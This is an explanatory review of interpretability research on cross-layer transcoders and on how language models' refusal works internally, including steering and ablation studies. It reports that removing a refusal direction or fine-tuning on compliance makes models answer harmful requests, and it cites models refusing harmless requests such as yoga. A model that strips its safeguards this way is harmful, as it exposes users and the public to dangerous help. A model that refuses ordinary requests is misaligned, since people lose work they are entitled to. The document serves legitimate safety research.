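The sum a − b + c − d is 4 for the input 1, −1, 1, −1 and at most 2 for any other, so this feature fires only for that input. Three more features with some of the signs swapped cover the other true inputs, and the total of all four equals i in all 16 cases. A single-layer network could compute the expression this way, but the original network has two layers and uses both.

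If the researchers ablate the second layer's neuron in the original network, nothing writes to the output direction, and the network cannot determine whether the expression is true. The CLT gives no reason to expect this, because it has no active features in that layer. A more specific test removes e, f, g and h from the second layer's input but leaves a, b, c and d in place. The neuron then computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0 for every input. If the second layer worked directly from the original inputs, as the CLT implies, this removal would change nothing.

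Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the intermediate step. The second-layer encoder had non-zero weights only for e, f, g and h, and its features were active only on the four true inputs.

One reader argued that it may make little difference which solution the CLT finds, because a single layer can solve this task. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original model solves the task, and perfect reconstruction doesn't achieve that. Another reader asked for an input on which the CLT and the network disagree, since a wrong explanation does the most harm when it leads to wrong predictions about new data. For the four-feature table above, one such input is a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 and d = −1. The original network has g = 2 and i = 1, but in the table no feature's total rises above 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, so the output is 0.

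The researchers welcomed this kind of test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness. Two networks could both multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A claim about a circuit's length needs the stricter standard, because a dictionary can predict every output correctly and still have the wrong number of steps.

### Why skipping a step costs so little

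The error follows from the way training penalises active features. For each active feature, the CLT pays a penalty proportional to

tanh(c × ‖W_dec‖ × a)

where a is its activation, c is a constant and ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. Suppose a feature writes to N layers, each time with a decoder vector of length r. By Pythagoras, the joined vector has length √N × r. N separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of N × r. For 16 layers, the single feature has a length of 4r and the separate features have a total of 16r.

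The tanh function increases the advantage because it levels off at 1. If c × r × a is 2, a feature that writes to one layer incurs a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96. Writing to a second layer raises the product to 2.83 and the penalty to 0.99. The shortcut therefore adds 0.03, while a faithful description, which activates a separate feature for the second layer, adds 0.96. Some dictionaries fix the number of active features instead of penalising them, so the additional decoder vectors add no penalty.

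A shortcut needs a larger dictionary. If the toy network had k pairs of inputs instead of two, the same two-layer design would need 2k + 1 neurons, while a lookup table would need a feature for each of the 2^k true inputs. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons against 1,024 features. But the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many exist, and a dictionary with millions of features has room for many tables of this size. With many more variables, the table becomes impossibly large, which may force a CLT to learn the real steps. The researchers acknowledge this limit of their example.

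Per-layer transcoders can also learn a mechanism that the model does not have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately. The correct solution has two features for every input, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the transcoder normally found it. Olah then repeated one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 percent of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that activated on this point and produced all three outputs. Using one feature instead of three reduced the sparsity penalty, but the original layer has no separate mechanism for this point.

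Olah presents the result as very preliminary. He also argues that such errors should be limited because a transcoder has to match the model after every layer. By analogy, two sorting algorithms that agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues similarly hope that reconstructing each layer's activations, and not just the final output, will keep a CLT close to the model. This safeguard failed in the Boolean example, where the CLT matched the output of both layers but still skipped a step because it could compute both outputs from the original inputs.

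### Signs of the same problem in language models

The researchers could not repeat the toy experiment on a language model because nobody knows its true circuits well enough, so they tested two predictions instead. If CLTs move computation into early features, the early layers should have unusually many active features, and attribution graphs should trace most of the output to those layers.

To test the first prediction, they trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with an average of 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the per-layer transcoders the number was similar across layers. They trained both on the same model and on all layers jointly, so neither the model's activations nor the joint training explains the excess in layer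 0 of the CLT.

For the second prediction, they used existing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. The several dozen prompts included memorised passages, handwritten prompts and random sentences from the internet. For each layer n, they calculated how much of the support for the most likely next token came from features up to that layer:

share(n) = positive edge weights from layers 0 to n / positive edge weights from all layers

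The share grew roughly evenly from the first layer to the last with per-layer transcoders, but with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of the support came from layers 0 and 1.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for GPT-2. The calculation assigns each feature to the layer where it reads, even if the feature writes to much later layers. A perfectly faithful CLT would therefore show some concentration too if many features form early and persist. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different projects, so differences in training may contribute. The evidence fits the theory, but it does not show how many of the early attributions replace real intermediate steps.

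For example, in the MIT licence, a standard text that permits people to reuse software, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders attribute this to two groups of late features. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in the same form, such as "edit" or "build". According to this graph, the model applies general knowledge of grammar and adds a smaller memorised correction.

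In the CLT's graph, a feature for "sell" and a feature for the commas in this particular list connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which encode single tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. The graph suggests that the model has memorised the passage and looks up the next word.

To test whether the verb-list features were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. When the researchers steered against two of the features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, the model's last, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention shifted its predictions towards forms like "publishing" in an invented licence that it could not have memorised. By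 this account, there is one known intermediate step between the verbs in the list and the predicted verb form, and altering that step changes the form of one word.

These tests make it unlikely that the features are artefacts of the per-layer transcoders, since steering with them had a consistent effect on text unrelated to the MIT licence. The tests do not establish how much the features contribute to the memorised prediction. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right about memorisation and the per-layer transcoders wrong. A reader suggested that the case might show only that this CLT had missed a middle feature. The researchers replied that the penalty encourages a CLT to miss such features, but agreed that they needed more cases.

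### The reason for cross-layer transcoders

CLTs address a problem that makes per-layer graphs too long. In cross-layer superposition, neighbouring layers can act like one large feed-forward block, each adding part of the same feature in the same direction. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a per-layer transcoder finds a new copy of the feature in each of these layers. The graph then shows a single signal as a series of nodes, but a CLT can represent it once.

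A transformer may also repeat a signal to keep it readable in later layers. In many models, including the 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues, the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, possibly because later layers outweigh old information with larger new signals instead of erasing it. Each block rescales the stream before reading it, so a signal of constant size becomes relatively weaker unless the model amplifies it. Counting each amplification as a step would exaggerate the length of the circuit.

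Ameisen and colleagues reported average path lengths of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, based on two graphs for a single prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the CLT merged them into features at layer 1. Merging removes repetition and makes tracing more reliable, because a dictionary that misses one of the seven features breaks the whole path.

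In the same example, the per-layer graph shows the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. The CLT's graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model has the same dynamic, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism. Part of the difference between 3.7 and 2.3 is therefore harmless repetition, but part may be real steps, and the averages do not show how much of each there is.

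Researchers can tell repetition from computation by comparing the directions that layers write to in the residual stream. If layers 5 and 6 write in the same direction, layer 6 may just be amplifying the signal. If layer 6 turns layer 5's output into a nearly orthogonal direction, layer 5 has computed something separate that layer 6 then transforms. Under this rule, the Copenhagen features would probably count as one step, and a change from Copenhagen to Denmark would count as another.

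Per-layer transcoders are not a reliable substitute for the true circuit either. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the original 18-layer model and to its simplified versions, and found that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders were about equally good at predicting the direction of the resulting changes. The per-layer version had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries its errors grew slightly faster after that. Per-layer graphs also traced less of the output back to the input on average. In the graphs for one example prompt, features connected 61 percent of the influence on the output to the input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37 percent with per-layer transcoders. Error terms accounted for the rest. A per-layer graph may therefore preserve more of the circuit's steps but fail to connect them to the prompt.

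The Haiku CLT has not removed every intermediate step. The bomb trace still contains features for making a bomb between the features for bombs and those for dangerous requests. The penalty encourages the removal of intermediate steps, an error that might be called depth collapse, but does not guarantee it for every chain.

### A test on a circuit that researchers already knew

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers some contrary evidence. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and applied it to the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A correct continuation is a two-digit number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, so the researchers could compare the CLT's features with those neurons.

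The CLT found similar features, and the most influential were often in later layers. The strongest feature for the answer "18" began at layer 8, about two thirds of the way through the model, and tended to activate just before the larger years in a text. In this case, the CLT did not move the decisive comparison to layer 0.

Attention may explain part of this. The model predicts the year at the last token, and features there cannot use the "11" until an attention head has copied it from an earlier position. A CLT feature reads from only one position, so it cannot skip that transfer. The toy network had no attention heads, so it had no such barrier. In a refusal, attention also has to carry information about the dangerous word to where the response begins, so a CLT could merge steps before or after the transfer but not the whole chain. Goodfire also used ReLU instead of JumpReLU as the activation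 function, which may have affected where the features formed.

The features only partly matched the known circuit. The strongest one promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it could promote 62 as the end year of a war that began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for 11. One of the more influential features, ranked 14th out of 137, promoted small numbers and worked against the correct answer.

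The features with narrow ranges resemble entries in a lookup table, as the depth-collapse theory would predict. A simpler explanation is that Goodfire selected the features with a single prompt containing the year 1711, so a feature tuned to numbers near 11 had a good chance of being included. Averaging scores over many starting years might have produced a cleaner circuit. The test shows that a CLT can recover relevant late features, but not whether it represents every step between the year and the answer.

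### What reconstruction errors may hide

A circuit can also look short because the dictionary failed to represent its beginning. Error terms have no incoming edges, so every chain that passes through one seems to start there.

A follow-up study examined what the error terms contribute to the subject-verb agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. In sentences that begin "The girl that the assistants hate", the researchers replaced the residual-stream error terms at the word "hate" with their averages in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, so the circuit retained hardly any of the model's preference for the correct verb.

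They then restored selected SAE features to their original values. A feature for plural subjects at layer 18 had seemed to depend strongly on the earlier error terms, but restoring it alone had no effect. Restoring the 25 most important features at layer 18 brought faithfulness to about 0.6, and also restoring the top 25 at layer 19 brought it to roughly 0.8. Restoring the top three features from each layer between 16 and 21 eliminated the effect of the ablation.

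The error terms thus seem to carry information that later becomes visible in SAE features. The most important error terms were in layers 14 to 17, a little past the middle of the model, and the features that compensated for them appeared soon afterwards. One possible explanation is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers build a feature together and the SAE detects it only once enough of its parts have accumulated. The error terms could also contain ordinary features that the SAE did not learn, or an older mechanism that the model still uses alongside the main one. A chain that seems to begin at layer 18 would then have earlier steps that the graph cannot show, especially if the SAE missed ordinary features.

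The experiment shows that restoring a small group of late features is enough to recover the behaviour, but not how many steps produced those features or whether all of the missing information normally passes through them. The error terms might also reach the output by another route that the restored features replaced.

The same study found that average faithfulness can be misleading. The formula divides by the difference between the full model's score and the score with everything averaged, which is close to zero when the model is unsure of the verb. A few such sentences can dominate the average. When the researchers kept only sentences on which the model was confident, the faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the others, so a short circuit's average faithfulness may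 not show how well it explains the behaviour in any one case.

### Changes to the training

The researchers who built the toy model suggest changing the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. A feature that writes to 16 layers would then have a total length of 16r, the same as 16 separate features. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried it on Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba, reported little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers.

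The tanh function may be one reason. If the sum stays inside the tanh, doubling the length raises the product in the earlier example from 2 to 4 but raises the penalty only from 0.96 to 0.999. A second layer still adds only 0.04 to the penalty, so removing the geometric advantage leaves most of the incentive in place.

Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. This would prevent a feature at layer 0 from replacing a computation at layer 30 in one step, although a CLT could still merge steps within each window. Training would also take much less compute, because in an 80-layer model a full CLT needs decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers and the limited version needs roughly 400. The compute required matters because *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* notes that CLTs are scarce, and researchers cannot compare several dictionaries if only one exists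 for a model.

Olah tested a different approach, called Jacobian matching. The Jacobian records how each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value network, every output depends on only one input, but the false feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs together. Penalizing this difference removed almost all of the false feature. In a real model, neurons that represent several features at once blur the Jacobian, so Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable.

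### Checks for a claimed short circuit

None of these remedies has been shown to work in large models, so for now each circuit has to be tested individually. A claim based on a CLT is more credible if it passes the following checks.

- The dictionary has a plausible number of active features in every layer that the link crosses. If a layer has no active features but ablating its neurons changes the response, the graph is missing part of the computation.
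- A graph from per-layer transcoders for the same prompt shows the same link, or extends it only with copies of the same feature. If a different feature appears in between and steering with it changes the response on varied prompts, it probably belongs in the circuit.
- Most of the influence on the semantic feature and the action feature comes from other features, not from error terms.
- The link predicts what happens on prompts that differ from the ones used to find it, including prompts that separate the semantic feature from the words that usually accompany it.
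- The effect remains when researchers prevent the layers in between from responding to the semantic feature.

The last check is the most direct, but researchers cannot do it with the usual CLT intervention. When they suppress a feature over a range of layers, they also remove everything it writes to the later layers in that range. In the toy network, suppressing a first-layer feature this way would change i directly and appear to confirm the false link from A to C. Ameisen and colleagues describe a related risk of counting an effect twice, since what a feature writes to one layer may cause what it writes to the next.

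In a better experiment, researchers change only what the semantic feature writes in its own layer and let the original model compute the rest. They then repeat the change while holding the feed-forward outputs of the layers in between at their original values. If the action feature responds equally in both runs, the link does not depend on those feed-forward blocks. If it responds only in the first run, the graph is missing at least one step. For the trace in which bomb features seemed to activate refusal features directly, this comparison could show whether the model itself had no intermediate step for the idea of making a bomb or whether the CLT had left that step out.

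## From recognised harm to refusal

Refusal is the best-studied example of excitation, in which recognition switches on an action feature. Refusals are easy to detect because they tend to begin with the same few words, and researchers can use existing public collections to compare harmful and harmless requests. They studied the action feature first, before the recognition that switches it on.

### A single direction for refusal

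In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal that makes a chat model refuse. They studied 13 open models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They measured these activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers that follow the user's message and open the assistant's turn. They then chose the vector from one layer and position by its effect on refusal.

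Adding this vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When they removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. The selected layers ranged from 26 percent of the way through the model (Llama-2 70B) to 78 percent (Qwen 72B), with a median of 56 percent. The researchers had excluded the last fifth of each model, where a direction might represent little more than the word "I".

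It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and accept that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger". The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the two averages reflected differences in both the requests' content and the models' responses. If a harm signal normally leads to refusal, a vector for harm could have passed the same tests as a vector for refusal.

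This direction may not be the only one that controls refusal. When it was removed from Llama-2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to about 80 percent of test requests without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 23 percent with the prompt. The researchers' analysis suggested that the content of those instructions could not fully explain the gap, but something in that setting preserved most refusals. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones that each contain infinitely many directions that can control refusal.

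*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals for safety reasons resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering with the different directions had similar effects on how often the model refused. The researchers explain this by saying that all the kinds share a core of refusal features, while each also has additional features that shape the style of the refusal. The single direction found in 2024 probably summarises the shared core well but misses most of what is specific to each kind.

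### Harm and refusal at different tokens

To separate recognition from response, researchers need requests on which the two disagree. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and compared each of these exceptions with the averages for the normal cases:

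score = cosine similarity to refused harmful requests − cosine similarity to answered harmless requests

The models answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, these exceptions grouped by content, so a harmful request usually had a positive score even if the model answered it. At the last template token, just before the response begins, they grouped by response, so harmless requests that the model refused had positive scores. This second pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

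Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions produced refusals in up to 94 percent of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100 percent. Steering worked best at layers 9 and 11 of 32 (28 and 34 percent of the model's depth), but the model's own chain may start and end at other layers. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

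Since either direction can lead to a refusal, the researchers designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each instruction, they added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm signal should make the model answer "Certainly", while a stronger refusal signal should still make it answer "No".

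In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful instructions produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar in the other models and with other wordings of the question.

One weakness of this test is that "No" is a typical word of refusal, so the refusal direction may promote it whatever the question. However, that would make the direction an even clearer action feature. The harmfulness direction behaves as a semantic feature should. It leads to refusal in an ordinary conversation and to agreement in this task, which is harder to explain as a preference for certain words.

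Zhao and colleagues identified directions for harmfulness and refusal but did not trace the steps between them, so the number of steps is unknown. They found that harmfulness directions vary between kinds of risk, while refusal directions are more alike, as expected if many kinds of recognition feed a common response. When they trained the models further on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models also began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. The training seems to have acted on the later steps between recognition and refusal, or on another route to the response.

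A model can also refuse a request without recognising harm in it. The harmless requests that Llama 2 refused had clearly low harmfulness scores, so something other than recognised harm must have activated the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues link this to an earlier hypothesis that superficial features of the wording can trigger a refusal.

### From particular harms to harmful requests

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the bomb trace, breaks down how the model recognises harm. The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, which allows connections between features to be estimated across many prompts as well as for a single prompt. They started from a general feature for harmful requests and followed its connections backwards to features for particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems, and forwards to refusal features deeper in the model.

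The particular features respond mostly to the kind of ordinary text that models read in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The general feature responds to many kinds of harmful request, but mainly in conversations between a human and an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that pretraining produces many separate features for harm, and that later training connects these to a general feature that triggers refusal. This account has one known intermediate step between a particular harm and refusal, whereas the bomb trace had two.

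*CRaFT* (2026) points out that earlier circuit tracing mostly examined individual prompts and often relied on human labels. The study of Haiku used human labels too, but it partly meets the first criticism because the researchers also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. They found several dozen strongly connected features that were consistently influential when the model refused. These features fell loosely into several groups, which again suggests a more complicated mechanism than a single yes-or-no classifier.

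A model can recognise a dangerous topic without starting the chain that leads to refusal. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. The gate that triggers this refusal must therefore respond to the combination.

The researchers found evidence of a similar gate in a case where it failed. They gave Haiku a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle, and the model spelled the word out and began to answer before it refused. At the word "bomb", features for bombs and for how-to requests were both active, but features for making a bomb were not. The features for harmful requests mostly stayed off, and the two nearest candidates reached only about 30 and 10 percent of their activation on the direct question. When the researchers activated one of the features for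 making a bomb at that word, features for harmful requests also became active.

This intervention supports an excitatory link from "making a bomb" to "harmful request" and suggests that the idea of making a bomb is a real intermediate step in Haiku. But the researchers had to raise the feature to ten times the activation it reached later in the same response. A signal that strong can push another feature over its threshold even if the normal signal could not do so alone.

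### Three requests near the border

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction instead of from the first word of the response. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, they measured how strongly the activation at the last template token pointed along that direction at layer 15. They then calculated how this measurement would change with small changes to the activations at layer 5, and scored each SAE feature there:

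score = Σ over prompt tokens of (slope of the refusal signal · decoder vector of the feature)

A feature with a large positive score should make refusal more likely. The stretch runs from 19 to 58 percent of the way through the model's 26 layers.

The researchers suspected that slopes would be uninformative for requests the model already refuses, so they wrote three harmless requests close to the border of refusal that Gemma normally answers. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person, one asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and one asked how to get a client to transfer money for a service.

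The highest-scoring features represented harmful interpretations of each request, such as "sexual content" for the hug, "infectious disease" and "death" for the experiment, and "scam" and "fake" for the payment. For the hug, the researchers also looked at the most negative scores and found features for friendly gestures, farewells and greetings. Some features thus seem to strengthen the refusal signal, while others weaken it.

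To test these features, the researchers added them to the prompt tokens, but not the generated tokens, at roughly their maximum natural activation. Several caused refusals that matched the feature. With "infectious disease", Gemma refused on the grounds that the experiment might involve a "potentially dangerous pathogen". With "scam", it refused to explain how to scam people. Adding the refusal direction produced refusals with more generic reasons. The "apocalypse" feature needed 1.5 times its maximum, and the model then responded that nobody could create a bacterium that would cause a global pandemic. In a separate check on the hugging prompt, randomly selected features changed the refusal signal less.

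As one reader pointed out, the stated reasons are weak evidence about the cause, because a model may begin to refuse first and produce a justification afterwards. The added feature is still in the prompt when the model writes its explanation, so it could shape the explanation even if it did not help trigger the refusal. Better evidence is that the slopes correctly predicted which features would cause refusal.

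The slope combines all routes between layers 5 and 15, so it shows that early features can influence refusal, but not how many steps that influence takes. Lee and colleagues also chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the prompts themselves. Their study is good evidence that links from meaning to refusal exist, but it gives little indication of how often those links determine the response to an ordinary harmful request.

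### Measuring the link

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues measured how much the refusal features depend on the harm features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they selected the ten SAE features most similar to the refusal direction. They then used attribution patching with integrated gradients, the method behind EAP-IG, to estimate each feature's effect on the first token of the response, and kept the most influential features.

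They separated harm from refusal by comparing seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They classed features that appeared in the sets for all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features. This gave seven refusal features for Gemma and ten for Llama. This division is unusual because it is based on where a feature has an effect rather than on a description of the text that activates it. Some of the refusal features were for caution, restrictions and the need for approval, which fit their role.

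To test the link, the researchers multiplied the activations of the harm features by −3 and observed the refusal features at the template tokens, where they are most active. They defined

suppression rate = (A − A′) / A

where A is the activation of the refusal features on the unchanged prompt and A′ their activation after the intervention. If the activation falls from 10 to 5, the rate is 0.5. For comparison, they did the same with a random set of features 100 times larger. They also recorded the drop in the probability that the response would begin with "I".

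| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Drop for "I", harm features | Drop for "I", random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

These are averages over the seven categories. A few harm features suppressed the refusal features much more than a far larger random set did, so general damage to the model cannot explain most of the effect. The random set affected Llama more than Gemma, perhaps because Llama tolerates such interventions less well. For the experiments on whole responses, the researchers had chosen a multiplier of only −1 for Llama.

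Another experiment by Yeo and colleagues comes close to testing whether the harm features act through the refusal features. They changed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values, then examined the full responses. This had little effect on refusal in Llama, as one would expect if most of the harm features' influence passes through the refusal features. It had more effect in Gemma, so some of the influence there probably bypasses the refusal features. The researchers also found that Gemma's harm features can be active on the template tokens, where they may act on the response more directly.

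The suppression rate may exaggerate how much the refusal features depend on harm features, because a multiplier of −3 removes a feature and also adds an opposite signal that never occurs in normal use. The harm features also came from a pool of features that resemble the refusal direction. Their average similarity to it was 0.19, close to the 0.23 of the refusal features. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from a single signal that the dictionaries at neighbouring layers represent slightly differently, rather than from one feature acting on another.

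The same selection makes it hard to say where the chain starts. The refusal direction came from layer 15 of 26 in Gemma (58 percent of the depth) and layer 11 of 32 in Llama (34 percent). In Gemma, layers 12 to 16 (46 to 62 percent) had the largest shares of selected features, but there are no separate figures for harm and refusal. The number of steps is also uncertain. Some features for violence, legal terms and consequences appeared in several categories but not in all. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a chain might run from harm to refusal through two intermediate steps, legality and consequences, but they did not test this order.

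Results were more mixed when the researchers compared activity without intervening. They took disguised harmful requests that the models had answered and restated them plainly, which made the models refuse. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73 percent less active on the disguised versions and the harm features were 49 percent less active, so weaker recognition of harm could explain much of the weaker refusal. In Llama, the refusal features were 40 percent less active but the harm features only 10 percent less. Something else must have reduced the activity of Llama's refusal features, unless recognition depended on harm features outside the selected set.

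### Features that replace one another

Finding a real link from recognised harm to refusal doesn't rule out others. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of backup features in the same two models. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of SAE features that ended the refusal when removed together. They found such a set for about 70 percent of the prompts in Llama and 33 percent in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features ended no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma.

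The sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, of which 77 and 1,656, respectively, were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers removed only the active features, refusal ended for just 43 percent of the prompts in Llama and 12 percent in Gemma, even though an inactive feature contributes nothing and removing it should have no effect. They conclude that removing the active features switches on dormant ones, which then sustain refusal. The effect resembles that of backup attention heads.

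The tokens on which the dormant features became active complicate this explanation. After the researchers removed the active set in Llama, 74 percent of the dormant features became active on special tokens, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. Attention only draws on the current and earlier tokens, so this first token carries no information about the request. A feature that becomes active there is responding to the intervention and cannot have recognised the harm independently. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens, with the largest share, 16 percent, on the first token.

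Dormant features can still influence the response. When Prakash and colleagues increased them on the first token in Gemma, the model called meditation harmful, and at higher values it called meditation illegal and refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same procedure only made the model repeat the word "no". The dormant features may therefore include both backups for refusal and side effects of the ablation, but the experiment does not show how many there are of each.

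The researchers also used a statistical model that takes pairs of features into account to look for additional active features. In Llama, removing only these additional features ended the refusal for 330 of the 372 prompts on which removing the active features in the original sets had worked. It also switched off an average of 12 percent of the active features in the original sets and weakened the rest by 81 percent, so the two groups are probably connected parts of one mechanism rather than independent routes. In Gemma, removing only the additional features ended the refusal for just eight prompts and left the original sets almost unchanged, whereas removing the original sets switched off all of the additional features.

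The study also leaves it unclear how well its features represent harm. Most features in the original sets seemed to concern programming or punctuation, and only some harm or violence. When three people assigned features to types of harm, their majority labels matched labels based on the features' activations in only 13 percent of cases. The labels may be misleading, however. Anthropic's researchers found that features for harmful requests often respond on the line breaks after a request, so a feature that appears to detect line breaks could carry information about the sentence before it. Prakash and colleagues also cite a finding that SAEs trained from different starting points share only about 30 percent of their features, so another SAE might have produced a different list.

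Redundancy is not a serious problem for the weakest version of the claim, that some semantic features control an action feature through few steps. A backup that is inactive on an ordinary prompt does not contribute to the ordinary refusal, and the link from harm features to refusal features in Yeo and colleagues' experiments can exist alongside other links. The evidence for this version is weakest on the number of steps, because only the traces of Haiku identify intermediate features, and those traces depend on a transcoder that can leave steps out.

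The stronger claim, that such a link accounts for most refusals, is harder to defend. Backup mechanisms can produce a refusal when the link is ablated, so a refusal that survives ablation is only partial evidence against the link's importance. But the supporting evidence comes mainly from reversing or amplifying signals, and much of it concerns the refusal features or the first word of the response. Llama 2 also refuses some requests with low harmfulness scores, so recognised harm is not always the cause. In Llama 3.1, most of the selected harm features do seem to act through the few refusal features, but the path from the request to those harm features is still largely unknown.

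Refusal is only one example, and researchers did not choose it at random, so it gives limited support to the broadest version of the claim, that most high-level behaviours work this way. Redundancy also makes attribution graphs a less reliable basis for generalisation, because they omit every backup mechanism that is inactive on the prompt. Researchers surveying such graphs could find a short chain behind each behaviour and still wrongly predict the effect of cutting it.

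## Attention heads between recognising and refusing

In most dangerous requests, the word that reveals the danger comes several tokens before the response begins, so attention heads have to carry the information forward. Because attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, they show what a head copied but not why it copied from that position.

Sometimes the decisive part of the computation is which position an attention head attends to. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The original graph for this prompt has a direct link from the letter B in the list to the answer "B", but this link does not explain why the model answered B rather than A or C.

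### Explaining where a head looks

To fill this gap, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break attention scores down into pairs of features. The current position supplies the query, an earlier position supplies the key, and the head's score for that earlier position is

score = x_query · (W x_key)

where the x vectors come from the residual stream and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. An SAE can rewrite both vectors as sums of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs:

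score = Σ (activation of query feature × activation of key feature × weight of the pair) + terms for biases and errors

Attention scores multiply the activations of paired features, so a pair contributes nothing unless both features are active, whereas ordinary gating adds separate contributions. This allows a head to check whether two parts of a prompt match. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones only where these heads compute their scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

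In the question about the war, the heads attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when features at the current position indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due. Interventions that moved the "correct answer" features from one option to another supported this explanation. The researchers could not trace how the model determines which answer is correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

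Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph. This is impractical with transcoders, because the number of routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw links only between neighbouring layers. The number of links in such a graph therefore mostly reflects the number of layers and cannot be used to count steps.

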